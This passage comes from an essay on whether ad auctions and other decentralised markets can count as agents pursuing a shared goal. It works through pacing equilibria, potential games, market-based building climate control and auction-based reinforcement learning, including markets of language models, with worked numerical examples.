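That is a good reason to distrust the company's description, but it doesn't show that the description is false. Even if the description is true, it doesn't excuse the company, because agency in a system doesn't cancel the duties of the people who made it. A delivery firm usually has to pay when its driver hits a cyclist while working, even though the driver is a full agent who chose to look at his phone. A dog has goals, and its owner is still responsible for leaving the gate open. The owner needs to keep the gate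 shut because the dog may act on those goals.

Even if the auction is only a tool, its operator may not have intended or foreseen what happened to the borrowers. The operator's responsibility depends less on whether the auction is an agent than on what the operator could have predicted, what it found out and what it could change. On the first day, it was careless at worst. After a month it has the figures, and if it leaves the model alone it is choosing to let the pattern continue. Operators can sometimes correct such patterns, as Meta did when it changed how it delivers housing ads to reduce differences by race and sex.

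The lender shares the blame, since it set the target and could have checked who was applying. But it sees only its own applicants, while the operator can compare every lender's ads. If one lender withdraws, another will probably buy the same impressions, whereas a change to the operator's model affects every lender. The operator therefore has the larger duty, at least once it has reason to suspect harm. That duty includes checking the effects of its rules, because it can't fully predict how bidders will adapt.

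The Google ruling fits this way of assigning responsibility. Judge Brinkema held the company liable for its policies and contract terms, without needing to find that anyone at Google had chosen who won a particular impression. The ruling shows that a court can hold an operator to account without deciding whether the auction is an agent. It is not evidence on that question, because an auction could not have been a defendant.

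## Whether the bidders' separate aims add up to one objective

An ad auction could have a desire of its own, in List and Pettit's sense, if the advertisers' separate targets combined into one objective function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. An observer could then predict who wins each impression by finding the highest-scoring outcome. Researchers have proved that such a formula exists for one common type of auction.

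### Budget pacing in first-price auctions

The proof is about first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. Advertisers stay within their budgets by pacing, which means that each one bids its value times a multiplier between 0 and 1. In *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets*, Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019) define a pacing equilibrium as a set of multipliers where no advertiser spends more than its budget, and any advertiser with money left over has a multiplier of 1 and so bids its full value.

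Take two advertisers, A and B, and two impressions, X and Y. A has a budget of 4 and B has a budget of 100.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's value | 10 | 6 |
| B's value | 3 | 5 |
| A's bid, with a multiplier of 0.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| B's bid, with a multiplier of 1 | 3 | 5 |

A wins X for 4, which is its whole budget. B wins Y for 5 and has 95 left, so it has no reason to lower its bids. Both conditions hold. If A's multiplier were 1, A would win both impressions and owe 16.

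The advertisers get a total value of 15 (10 for A and 5 for B). Giving both impressions to A would produce 16, so the auction maximises something other than total value.

### The Eisenberg-Gale program

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published an optimisation problem that economists now use to find prices in markets where buyers have fixed budgets. Conitzer and his co-authors use a later version, which lets buyers keep some of their money:

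maximise the sum, over all advertisers *i*, of *Bᵢ* × ln *uᵢ* − *δᵢ*

subject to three limits:

- for each advertiser *i*, *uᵢ* ≤ *δᵢ* + the sum over all impressions *j* of *vᵢⱼ* × *xᵢⱼ*
- for each impression *j*, the shares *xᵢⱼ* add up to at most 1
- no *xᵢⱼ* or *δᵢ* is negative

Here *Bᵢ* is advertiser *i*'s budget, and *vᵢⱼ* is the value of impression *j* to that advertiser. The program chooses the other three quantities. Advertiser *i* gets a share *xᵢⱼ* of impression *j*, which can be a fraction because each "impression" can stand for a large batch of identical ones. The advertiser keeps an amount of money *δᵢ*, and *uᵢ* is the value it wins plus that money. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of value count for less as an advertiser gets more.

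The program's solution determines the prices and multipliers, though neither appears in the program itself. An advertiser's multiplier is *Bᵢ* ÷ *uᵢ*. The price of an impression is the rate at which the best possible score would rise if there were slightly more of it. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the program's solutions are exactly the pacing equilibria, and that the equilibrium multipliers are unique. Ties can allow more than one way to allocate the impressions, but the prices, the revenue and how well each advertiser does stay the same.

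The program becomes simpler in the example. B has far more money than it can usefully spend, so the best *δ* for B is whatever brings *u* up to 100. B then contributes its value plus a constant. As long as A spends its whole budget, the score is, apart from that constant,

4 × ln(A's value) + B's value

| Who wins | A's value | B's value | Total value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins X, B wins Y | 10 | 5 | 15 | 14.2 |
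| A wins both | 16 | 0 | 16 | 11.1 |
| A wins Y, B wins X | 6 | 3 | 9 | 10.2 |

If B won both and A kept its money, the score would be 9.5. The equilibrium therefore scores higher than the other three ways of assigning whole impressions.

Splitting an impression doesn't raise the score either. Moving 1% of Y from B to A would add about 0.024 to A's part of the score and take 0.05 off B's. These amounts are 1% of A's bid for Y, 2.4, and 1% of B's, 5. By comparing bids, the exchange in effect compares how much each advertiser's win would add to the common score, although it has no information about the score.

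### What happens when supply grows

If a second copy of X comes up for sale and A keeps its multiplier at 0.4, A wins both copies and owes 8, twice its budget. A has to lower its multiplier to 0.3, where its bid for X is 3, the same as B's. At that price, A's budget buys 4/3 copies. B buys the remaining 2/3 of a copy for 2 and still wins Y for 5.

To check this against the program, write *a* for the number of copies of X that A gets. The score is now

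4 × ln(10*a*) + 5 + 3 × (2 − *a*)

The score is 17.21 if A gets one copy and 16.98 if it gets both. It is highest, at 17.36, when A gets 4/3 of a copy, because that is where 4 ÷ *a* = 3. A's value is then 13.3, so the program also gives A the right multiplier, 4 ÷ 13.3 = 0.3.

The market thus responds to new supply exactly as a single optimiser with this objective would. A did not need to know about the second copy, only that it was overspending. Total value rises from 15 to 20.3, and revenue from 9 to 11. Conitzer and colleagues show that extra supply never lowers either one in a first-price pacing equilibrium.

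A version of the program that uses only the multipliers helps to explain how separate adjustments can serve one objective. Xie, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing*, use this version to compute equilibria for LinkedIn's ad market. With one ad per page, it finds the multipliers, none of them above 1, that minimise

(sum of the winning bids) − (sum over advertisers of budget × ln multiplier)

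In the original example, with B's multiplier at 1, this function falls from 16 when A's multiplier is 1 to 12.77 at 0.5 and 12.67 at 0.4, then rises to 12.82 at 0.3. Its slope with respect to the logarithm of an advertiser's multiplier is that advertiser's spending minus its budget. An advertiser that overspends and lowers its multiplier therefore moves the market in a direction that lowers the function, even though the advertiser has never calculated it. Real bidding may not reach the minimum, because all the advertisers adjust at once and in jumps.

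### From a theorem to a goal

The theorem shows only that equilibria and solutions coincide. The claim that the market has a goal is an inference from this result, and it is open to several objections.

The Eisenberg-Gale objective is fixed beforehand, so it avoids the objection that any behaviour maximises some function if an observer may choose the function afterwards. It also predicts what will happen with impressions that have never been on sale, which is the kind of prediction that the test of agency based on prediction requires.

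A harder objection is that lifeless things also respond this way. A chain hanging between two hooks takes the shape with the lowest centre of gravity, and if someone hangs a weight on it, it moves to the new lowest position. Unlike the links of a chain, the parts of an ad market correct their own errors, but no part measures the common score. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for signals from the goal, so on their account the goals still seem to belong to the advertisers.

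It is also unclear which objective to attribute to the market. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the equilibrium brings in at least as much revenue as any other multipliers that keep all advertisers within their budgets. An observer could therefore describe the market as maximising budget-weighted value or as maximising the operator's revenue within the advertisers' budgets. Both descriptions fit the equilibrium, so the observer can't choose between them from behaviour at equilibrium alone.

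Finally, the budgets are part of the objective. A bigger budget changes what the market maximises, whereas new supply changes only what is possible. So if the market is an agent, anyone with money can change its goals. Suppose two advertisers share a batch of impressions worth 12 to the first and 3 to the second, and each has a budget of 1. The price is 2, and each gets half, for a total value of 7.5. If the second advertiser's budget doubles, the price rises to 3 and the first can afford only a third, so total value falls to 6. (The printed example in Conitzer's paper gives the second advertiser a value of 2, which is too low for the price to rise.)

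This objection isn't decisive, since a government's goals also change when different people get the vote. But it makes the objective look more like a summary of who has money than like a purpose of the market itself.

### What the logarithm favours

The logarithm measures proportional gains, so doubling an advertiser's value counts the same whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. If all advertisers have equal budgets and spend them in full, the program maximises the geometric mean of their values, which economists call Nash welfare. Yang, Liao and colleagues treat Nash welfare as a balance between fairness and efficiency in *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024).

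They show that a simple rule can approach this balance without anyone solving the whole problem. Each item goes to whoever would gain the most in proportion to what they already have. For example, if one food bank has received 20 units of value and another 50, a delivery worth 3 to the first and 5 to the second goes to the first, because 3 ÷ 20 is more than 5 ÷ 50. This amounts to each bidder scaling its bids by a multiplier that falls as its own total rises. When the items come from a stable random source, the long-run averages approach those of the best possible allocation.

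The advertising market's objective therefore includes a kind of fairness, at least between advertisers with equal budgets, although nobody designed the market to be fair and no advertiser wants it to be. This fairness is the best candidate so far for a goal that belongs to the whole auction rather than to any of its parts.

### Pages with several ads

Real web pages often have several ad slots. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, extend the program to any system that picks the feasible outcome with the highest total of paced bids and charges winners what they bid. They assume the system can split or randomise outcomes and that values combine in a simple way. The equilibrium multipliers are again unique.

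In the single-slot case, every advertiser gets what it would have chosen at the going prices. This no longer holds when a page has two identical slots, because the winners might pay 4 and 3 for the same thing, and the one paying 4 would prefer the cheaper slot. The market still maximises one objective, so a common objective doesn't depend on every buyer being satisfied.

Xie and colleagues solved the multi-slot program on LinkedIn production data for each of 23 days, to within a certified error of 3%. They chose first-price rules because these make the calculation tractable, and they note that their model need not match the auction a platform runs. Their method also works in hindsight with complete information, whereas a live bidder has only past traffic data. Their results show that a central computer can calculate the equilibrium of a large market, but they don't show that live bidding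 reaches it.

### Potential games and internet traffic

Budget pacing is one of many systems in which separate aims reduce to a single function. Game theorists have a general name for games of this sort. In a potential game, as Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1996, there is one function *P* of everyone's choices such that, whenever one player changes their choice and the others don't,

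change in that player's payoff = change in *P*

If players take turns improving their own positions, they raise *P* without trying to. When there are finitely many choices, they must eventually stop, at a point where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

Say ten drivers choose between a main road, which takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and a bypass, which always takes 6.5 minutes. Six of them end up on the main road. A seventh would need 7 minutes there, and any of the six would lose half a minute by leaving. Since drivers want less time rather than more, their potential is a quantity that falls. With *n* drivers on the main road, it is

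(1 + 2 + … + *n*) + 6.5 × (10 − *n*)

It comes to 47.5 with five drivers on the main road, 47 with six and 47.5 with seven, so it is lowest at the equilibrium.

No driver cares about this quantity, and it differs from the drivers' total driving time, which is 62 minutes with six drivers on the main road and only 54.5 with three. The drivers behave as if they shared a goal, but neither they nor a traffic planner would choose it. A common function is therefore weak evidence of a purpose in the ordinary sense.

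Internet congestion control is closer to budget pacing. Computers that send data over shared links have to slow down when the links fill up, and no central controller sets their speeds. Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan (1998), in *Rate control for communication networks*, analysed a rule in which each link charges a price that rises with its traffic. Each sender has an amount *w* that it is willing to pay per second, and changes its rate in proportion to

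*w* − rate × (total price along its route)

A sender speeds up when it pays less than *w* and slows down when it pays more, which is another form of budget pacing. Kelly and his colleagues proved that the rates settle where they maximise a single function for the whole network, the sum of *w* × ln(rate) over all senders minus a penalty for congestion. That sum has the same form as the Eisenberg-Gale objective.

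A network might have two links in a row that can each carry 12 megabits per second. One sender uses both links, and two others use one link each. If all three have the same *w* and the links fill up, maximising the sum of the logarithms gives the long-distance sender 4 and the others 8 each. The total is 20, although the network could carry 24 if the long-distance sender got nothing. The ad auction likewise reached 15 instead of 16, because maximising a sum of logarithms avoids leaving anyone with very little, even when that lowers the total.

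Engineers had added congestion control to the internet about ten years before this analysis, to stop traffic from overwhelming the network. Researchers later showed that the standard rules also approximately maximise a sum of this type, with other curves in place of the logarithm. So a decentralised system can have a shared objective for years before anyone writes it down. Few people would call the internet an agent for that reason, so either a shared objective isn't enough for agency, or agents are much more common than most people think.

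### Bidders who want profit

The results for first-price auctions depend on advertisers following the pacing rule. In the first example, A paid 4 for X although B bid only 3, so A could have won X for just over 3. Afiouni and Kroer stress that a first-price pacing equilibrium balances budgets and prices, and that the bidders in it aren't making their best replies to each other.

The same two advertisers would no longer have a common objective if they had ample budgets and each chose a multiplier to maximise its own profit. If A's multiplier starts at 0.2 and B's at 0.6, A wins X and B wins Y.

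1. B lowers its multiplier to 0.3. It still wins Y, and its profit rises from 2 to 3.5.
2. A raises its multiplier to 0.3 and wins both impressions. Its profit rises from 8 to 11.2.
3. B goes back to 0.6 and wins Y again. Its profit rises from 0 to 2.
4. A goes back to 0.2 and still wins X. Its profit rises from 7 to 8.

Every step helps the advertiser who takes it, yet after four steps the multipliers are back at their starting values. A potential would have to rise at each step and still end where it started, so none can exist. No pair of multipliers is stable in this example. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, prove that a market can lack an equilibrium with only two bidders and two items. They also show that no fast general method can tell whether a market of this kind has an equilibrium, unless many other famously hard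 problems can also be solved fast.

How much this matters depends on how much bidders would gain by abandoning the pacing rule. In simulations by Conitzer and colleagues, a bidder who could change only its multiplier usually had almost nothing to gain once there were six bidders. But nearly all the simulated bidders had tight budgets, and those with looser budgets had more to gain. The case for a common objective is therefore strongest when there are many bidders with tight budgets.

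### Second-price auctions

Changing the payment rule also causes problems, even if every bidder follows the pacing rule. In *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2017) prove that second-price auctions with pacing always have an equilibrium but can have several with very different outcomes.

Suppose advertisers C and D have budgets of 4 each. C values impression P at 10 and Q at 5, and D values P at 5 and Q at 10. In a second-price auction, this market has three equilibria:

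| | Even | C held back | D held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's multiplier | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D's multiplier | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C pays | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D pays | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| C's value | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| D's value | 10 | 11 | 8 |

In the second equilibrium, C and D both bid 5 for P. C's budget covers four fifths of it, and D buys the remaining fifth for 1. D also wins Q and pays C's bid of 2.5.

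The market has several equilibria because each advertiser's bids set the other's prices. If C bids less, D pays less for what it wins and can bid more, which raises C's prices and forces C to bid less. Under the first-price rule, the same market has one equilibrium, with both multipliers at 0.4.

The same budgets and values can lead to any of the three outcomes, so an objective that depends only on budgets and values could fit them all only if all three scored equally well on it. Total value and revenue don't meet this condition, because both are higher in the even equilibrium. Conitzer and colleagues studied second-price auctions and found multiple equilibria only very rarely in randomly generated markets, so the problem may not be common in practice.

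Second-price equilibria are also hard to compute. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, prove that finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but no one knows a fast general method for finding it. Even approximate equilibria are hard to find. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) shows that the problem stays hard if a pacing rule may hold an advertiser back while up to a third of its budget goes unspent. Liu (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, extends this to any fixed fraction less than the whole budget, even 99%.

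Many autobidders use return-on-spend targets, which cause further difficulty. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, shows that finding an exact second-price equilibrium for such bidders is as hard as any problem in FIXP, a broad class of problems whose solutions can be irrational numbers. In some of these markets, every equilibrium involves irrational numbers, even though all the advertisers' values are rational.

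The difficulty of finding an equilibrium doesn't by itself rule out a common objective, because many functions are hard to maximise. But it makes a formula as convenient as the Eisenberg-Gale program very unlikely, since a computer could use one to find equilibria quickly. It also makes bidders less likely to find an equilibrium reliably by trial and error. These are worst-case results, though, and Liu notes that fast methods exist when the number of either advertisers or impressions is small and fixed.

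### Why markets in general don't act like one person

Economists met the same problem long before online advertising. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked how a market's total demand must behave if every consumer is rational. They found that it must respect everyone's spending limits and depend only on relative prices, but can otherwise follow nearly any continuous pattern as long as no price is close to zero.

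For example, a couple each budget 8 a week for hot drinks. She buys four coffees first and spends the rest on tea, while he buys four teas first and spends the rest on coffee.

| | Coffee costs 2, tea costs 1 | Coffee costs 1, tea costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | 4 coffees | 4 coffees, 2 teas |
| He buys | 2 coffees, 4 teas | 4 teas |
| Together | 6 coffees, 4 teas | 4 coffees, 6 teas |

Together the two people spend 16 each week and buy more of whichever drink costs more. In both weeks, the other week's basket would have cost only 14. Each person's own choices are consistent, but a single shopper who bought the combined baskets would be contradicting herself, because each week she would be turning down the other week's basket even though it was cheaper.

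Alan Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) attacked the common practice in economics of modelling a whole economy as one rational person. Kirman argued that even when this representative fits the data, it can respond to a new policy differently from the people it represents. It can even prefer one situation to another when every real person in the economy prefers the opposite.

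The advertisers in the Eisenberg-Gale program avoid this problem because of how they use money. Eisenberg found in 1961 that a group of buyers acts like a single buyer if each one's budget is a fixed share of the total and each would divide a larger budget between goods in the same proportions as a smaller one. An advertiser short of money meets the second condition, since it would want twice as many of the same impressions if its budget doubled. The couple don't meet it, because if she had 16 instead of 8 in the first week, she would spend the extra on tea. So separate aims add up to one objective in special circumstances, and budget pacing in first-price auctions is one of them.

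### Wentworth's "Why Subagents?"

In his essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that a market can lack a utility function and still avoid accepting, one by one, a series of trades that leaves it worse off than before. He was responding to arguments called coherence theorems, which hold that someone whose choices don't fit one utility function can be led into such a series. These theorems support the view that a market without a single objective is confused and so can't be an agent.

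His argument works for any group whose members can each veto a change. For example, Anna and Ben run a café together and move only if neither objects. A shop in the town centre is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, and one by the harbour is worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben. Whichever shop they have, one of them will veto a move to the other shop.

No single utility function fits the pair's choices, even one that treats them as indifferent between the two shops. Suppose someone adds a new kitchen to the town shop, making it worth 4 to Anna and still 1 to Ben. The pair would take the improved shop over the old town shop, so if they had been indifferent before, they should now leave the harbour for it. But Ben still refuses. Even so, nobody can exploit the pair, because every change they accept leaves both of them at least as well off, so they will never end up back in their old shop with less money.

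The pair's choices depend on their history, since they keep whichever shop they found first. Wentworth thinks real markets are similar, because earlier trades determine who has money and so what the market will pay for later. If he is right, requiring one utility function is too strict a condition for agency, and a group with several could be a coherent agent.

The argument fits ad auctions only in part. Advertisers choose to bid, but nobody asks for their consent when a new bidder pushes up their prices. An auction can make some of its members worse off, which Anna and Ben's rule forbids.

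Wentworth later found a weakness in the argument himself. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that groups of this sort have a reason to turn into agents with one utility function. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally likely to find the town shop or the harbour shop, and don't yet know which. Someone might then offer to replace the town shop with a place worth 1 to Anna and 5 to Ben, or the harbour shop with a place worth 5 to Anna and 1 to Ben. If each had a veto, they would refuse either offer and expect 2 each. If they signed a contract in advance to accept both, they would expect 3 each. From then on they would act like one person who maximises the sum of their values.

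A contract like this would probably break competition law, because rival advertisers would be agreeing on how to bid. But the company that runs the auction could get much the same result by choosing all the bids itself.

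## Auctions built to act as a single controller

Engineers have built auctions to replace a single decision-maker, first in air conditioning and later in software that learns from rewards. Their designers wrote down the goal beforehand, so these systems are good cases for checking whether an auction can pursue a goal that none of its parts contains.

### Selling cold air to offices

In the early 1990s Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater, researchers at Xerox, built a market to share out cold air in an office building. Clearwater (1995), in *Auction-based control system for energy resource management in a building*, a patent, describes the procedure:

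1. Every minute between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., a central computer polls the thermostat in each room.
2. Each room's bidder, a piece of software, bids to buy cold air or offers to sell some. The volume and price depend on how far the room is from its desired temperature.
3. The computer finds the price at which supply meets demand.
4. It opens the dampers, the flaps that let air into a room, for rooms that bought, and closes them for rooms that sold.

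The money isn't real, and all the bidders can be procedures inside one computer program. The total amount of cold air is fixed during each auction, so trading only moves it between rooms.

A room sells if the following number is above 1, and buys if it is below 1:

(desired temperature ÷ actual temperature) × (average actual temperature ÷ average desired temperature)

Suppose every room is set to 20 degrees and the average temperature is 23. A room at 22 degrees gets (20 ÷ 22) × (23 ÷ 20) = 1.05, so it sells cold air even though it is 2 degrees too warm. The formula includes the building's averages, so it accounts for most other rooms being even warmer.

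### What the auction contributed

Huberman and Clearwater reported that their market outperformed conventional control. Ygge and Akkermans (1999), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, rebuilt it in simulation to find out why. The simulated building has 100 offices, 25 on each side. One pipe carries cold air past the offices in turn, and each can take at most half of what reaches it. The outdoor temperature peaks at 35 degrees, and the midday sun adds the equivalent of another 15 degrees on the south side.

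They kept Huberman and Clearwater's measure of error:

error = standard deviation, across offices, of (actual temperature − desired temperature)

The error is 1 for two offices that are 1 and 3 degrees too warm, but 0 for two that are both 10 degrees too warm, so it measures how evenly discomfort is spread across the offices and not how hot they are.

The conventional system gives each office its own controller, which increases the cooling every minute in proportion to how far the office is above its target temperature. With unlimited cold air, these controllers kept a test office within 0.06 degrees of its target. With a limited supply, offices near the start of the pipe got the cold air they needed, leaving too little for those at the far end. The market reduced the resulting error at least tenfold, which confirmed Huberman and Clearwater's claim.

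Ygge and Akkermans then removed parts of the market one at a time. Fixing the amount of money made no difference, and neither did replacing the bid prices with constants, 10 for every seller and 100 for every buyer. Finally, they removed the auction, so that each office took or gave up the volume it would have bid for, and the error fell to about a tenth of the market's.

This last result is partly due to the formulas, which made cool offices offer more cold air than warm ones requested. If two offices are set to 20 degrees but are at 19 and 21, the cool one offers about 10% more than the warm one requests. As a result, some cool offices couldn't sell in the auction. Without the auction, they could give up cold air that no office had bought. This evened out the temperatures but could leave the building warmer, and the error measure doesn't count that warming.

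All these versions used the building's average temperature and average target, which the conventional controllers didn't have. Ygge and Akkermans therefore gave the conventional controllers the same averages:

change in cooling = gain × (own gap − average gap)

Here a gap is the actual temperature minus the desired one, and the gain sets how strongly the controller reacts. This rule's error was also about a tenth of the market's. The original market had beaten the conventional controllers because it had more information, and the auction itself contributed nothing useful. Similarly, if an ad exchange shows ads to suitable people, that may be mostly because of the models that predict clicks.

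### A price that does the work of an average

Ygge and Akkermans next designed a market whose bidders don't need the averages. Each bidder calculates the change in cooling its office would want if cold air were unlimited, and loses points for ending up with anything else. In the simplest case, where all the offices have the same physical properties, a bidder maximises

−(change − wanted change)² − price × change

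The best choice is the wanted change minus half the price. The auctioneer, which is again software, looks for the price at which all the changes add up to zero, since the market can only move cold air around. Half of that price must equal the average wanted change, so each office gets

change = wanted change − average wanted change

This is the rule that the controllers with averages follow, and Ygge and Akkermans prove that the two systems behave identically as long as no office reaches its cooling limits.

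Suppose three offices are 1, 2 and 6 degrees too warm, and each wants one extra unit of cooling per degree. The price settles at 6. The first office gives up 2 units, the second gives up 1 and the third gains 3. A controller given the averages would start from the average gap of 3 and make the same changes. In the market, the price is the only information each bidder has about the other offices.

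| System | Information each office uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controllers | Own gap | At least 10 times the first market's |
| First market | Own gap and averages | (Basis for comparison) |
| First market without the auction | Own gap and averages | About a tenth |
| Controllers with averages | Own gap and averages | About a tenth |
| Redesigned market | Own gap and price | About a tenth (by proof) |

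Ygge and Akkermans sum this up as "local information + market communication = global control". The two designs are more alike than the slogan makes them sound, because both combine many local calculations with one shared number. Their "central" system still has a controller in every office and only adds a shared average. In the market, the auctioneer receives every bidder's demand at each price and could work out all the gaps from that.

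Even so, no part of the redesigned market contains its goal. Each bidder's formula covers only its own office, and the auctioneer only balances supply and demand. Yet the market as a whole evens out the gaps, and does so again when the sun moves from the east side to the west. It also has the feedback that is hard to find in a single ad auction, because the temperatures after one round of trading determine the bids in the next. This makes it goal-directed on Rosenblueth and colleagues' account, since the errors steer its behaviour.

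Researchers have applied the idea to other physical systems. *Power Markets for Controlling Smart Matter* (Guenther, Hogg and Huberman, 1997) proposed a market to hold a physical system near an unstable position, a task like balancing a broom on a fingertip. *Market-based temperature control system and method* (Huberman and Clearwater, 2004) is a patent on a market for cooling data centres. PNNL, a US national laboratory, extended market-based control from air conditioning to heating.

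### Buying the right to act

The office markets adjust one quantity towards a fixed target. Other tasks need a sequence of different actions, some of which are rewarded only later. In reinforcement learning, software learns such sequences from rewards, and a single learner usually chooses every action. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaces this learner with a group of simple ones that trade with each other. Each can do only one thing, such as move a robot left, and must buy the right to do it.

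Suppose a robot is at the closed end of a short corridor, two steps from a door. Reaching the door earns a reward of 10, and each step of delay reduces the value of later income by a tenth. One learner can move the robot left and another can move it right, and each has an exact copy. Once they have learnt what to bid, a round goes like this:

1. **Bids.** The right-movers each bid 9, and the left-movers each bid 8.1.
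2. **Winner.** The highest bidder wins, with a tie broken between the two right-movers.
3. **Payment.** The winner pays the second-highest bid, which is also 9 because of the copy.
4. **Action and resale.** The winner moves the robot to the middle of the corridor and sells the right to act there. The highest bid is 10, which is worth 9 after the delay.
5. **Reward.** The first move earns no reward. The buyer, again a right-mover, moves the robot to the door and collects the 10.

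A winner's profit in general is

reward + discount × highest bid in the next auction − second-highest bid in this one

where the discount is 0.9 in the example. The left-movers bid 8.1 at the start because moving left would leave the robot against the wall, where the right to act would sell for 9 one step later.

### Why the best plan is an equilibrium

In a second-price auction, a bidder can't do better than bid what the item is worth to it. Before the final action, the right to act is worth the reward the action will earn, so each learner bids that amount. One step earlier, the right is worth any immediate reward plus the discounted resale price, which reflects the best final action. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so each bid equals the total reward the group can expect if that learner acts now and the group acts as well as possible afterwards. The learner whose action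 is best for the group therefore always bids highest.

A single planner would solve the problem with the same backward calculation, known as the Bellman equation. Here the auction carries out that calculation through its prices, and each learner only has to consider its next sale. Chang and colleagues prove that these bids form a Nash equilibrium.

The copies prevent two problems. The first is that a winner could bid far more than it has to pay. If the right-mover had no copy in the middle of the corridor, it could bid 1,000 and pay only the left-mover's bid of 8.1, while the seller was credited with the full 1,000. The learners would overvalue getting the robot to that position. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. When an exact copy bids the same amount, the buyer pays what the seller receives.

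Second, the auction can have bad equilibria. Suppose one learner values the right to act at 1 and another values it at 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the learner that values acting less acts every time. A copy of the first learner would make such a high bid risky.

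The theorem guarantees only that the good equilibrium exists, so Chang and colleagues tested whether learners find it. In the simplest test, four actions earned 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Learners with copies bid closest to these values and chose the best action most reliably. In a second test, the group had to move along a row of six positions to reach a reward of 0.8. Groups without copies failed to learn the best route. The group that learned fastest had copies, and its sellers received exactly what buyers paid. When sellers were credited with the highest bid and buyers paid only the second-highest, bubbles appeared even with copies.

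A harder test used rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits. Each of six learners could apply a single rotation or shift, and the group earned a reward of 1 if a separate program then recognised the digit. After training, the average reward was 0.933, so the program recognised about 93% of the digits.

The test most relevant to agency had two rooms, a red door, a green goal and a blue goal. The learners already had skills for opening the door and reaching each goal. At first only the green goal earned a reward, and then the researchers moved the reward to the blue one. The group learnt to go to the blue goal, and did so faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a mouse adapts when the cheese moves, and the group as a whole passes it.

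Chang and colleagues write that "The society of agents is itself an agent", though they also call it an illusion that a corporation is a single agent. The first statement is weaker than it sounds, because they define an agent as any function that turns inputs into outputs, which would include a pocket calculator. The two-room test is better evidence for the statement than this definition is.

### Markets of language models

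In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985, in which simple rules bid to act, and to Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s. They call these designs deep markets, because the whole situation passes from one owner to the next. They also propose a wide market, in which learners own separate parts of the situation and work on them in parallel, much as a steelmaker buys iron ore without valuing the rest of the economy.

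The proposal included no experiments. It also assumes that some procedure can find the prices for all the parts at once, but computing them is often too hard. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that searching through large numbers of simple learners is less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks, and that the theory still lacks precise results on how well such markets work.

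Two groups have since tested deep markets made of large language models. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), every agent uses the same model but has its own instructions and a fixed bid. Among the agents whose conditions are met, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. Agents also pay rent. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of the rich ones. It sets a new agent's bid slightly above its rivals' so that the new agent gets at least one chance to act.

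On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a market of agents limited to short replies improved from 15.9% to 57.0% correct, while the same model working alone scored 51.9%. However, 57.0% was the best run, and the average was 43.9%, below the single model's score. A more convincing result came from a chip-design task, where the market's designs scored 39.3 on a measure combining energy use and delay (lower is better), against 43.1 for the same model working alone.

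*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) objects to the exact copies in Chang's design. In the corridor, the first winner paid 9 and got back 9, so it made no profit. A company that has to pay to run its model would have no reason to enter such a market, and even less reason to supply a copy that competes with it.

A lack of competition is also a problem. If a right-mover were the only bidder in the middle of the corridor, it could buy the right to act for almost nothing and keep nearly all of the 10. The learner that moved the robot there would earn almost nothing, and would stop if moving cost it anything. Gemp and colleagues found this kind of collapse in a simulated market with no competition.

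Markets between these extremes did better. If the best agent values the right to act at 10 and the next best at 8, the first can win a first-price auction by bidding just over 8, which leaves it a profit of almost 2 and still passes most of the value back. Gemp and colleagues report that, in tests that included mathematics problems and a simulated news market, agents with different costs and abilities made profits and solved more tasks than systems with a central coordinator. An auction can therefore work as a controller even when its bidders differ, provided there is enough competition.

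### What the designers had to arrange

These cases answer the objection that a system without a central controller can't pursue a goal unless some part of it contains that goal. They are weaker evidence about ad auctions, because their designers chose the rules and rewards to produce the result they wanted.

Ygge and Akkermans started with a controller that worked well and wrote the bidders' formulas to match it. Their bidders also report their needs honestly, which people might not do. If the occupant of the first office in the example claimed to be 4 degrees too warm instead of 1, the price would rise from 6 to 8. That office would keep the 2 units it should have given up, and the hottest office would gain 2 units instead of 3. The result from Chang's group depended on the right payment rule and some competition. Qi and colleagues found that changing the rent or the size of the rewards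 reduced their market's average score on MATH to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

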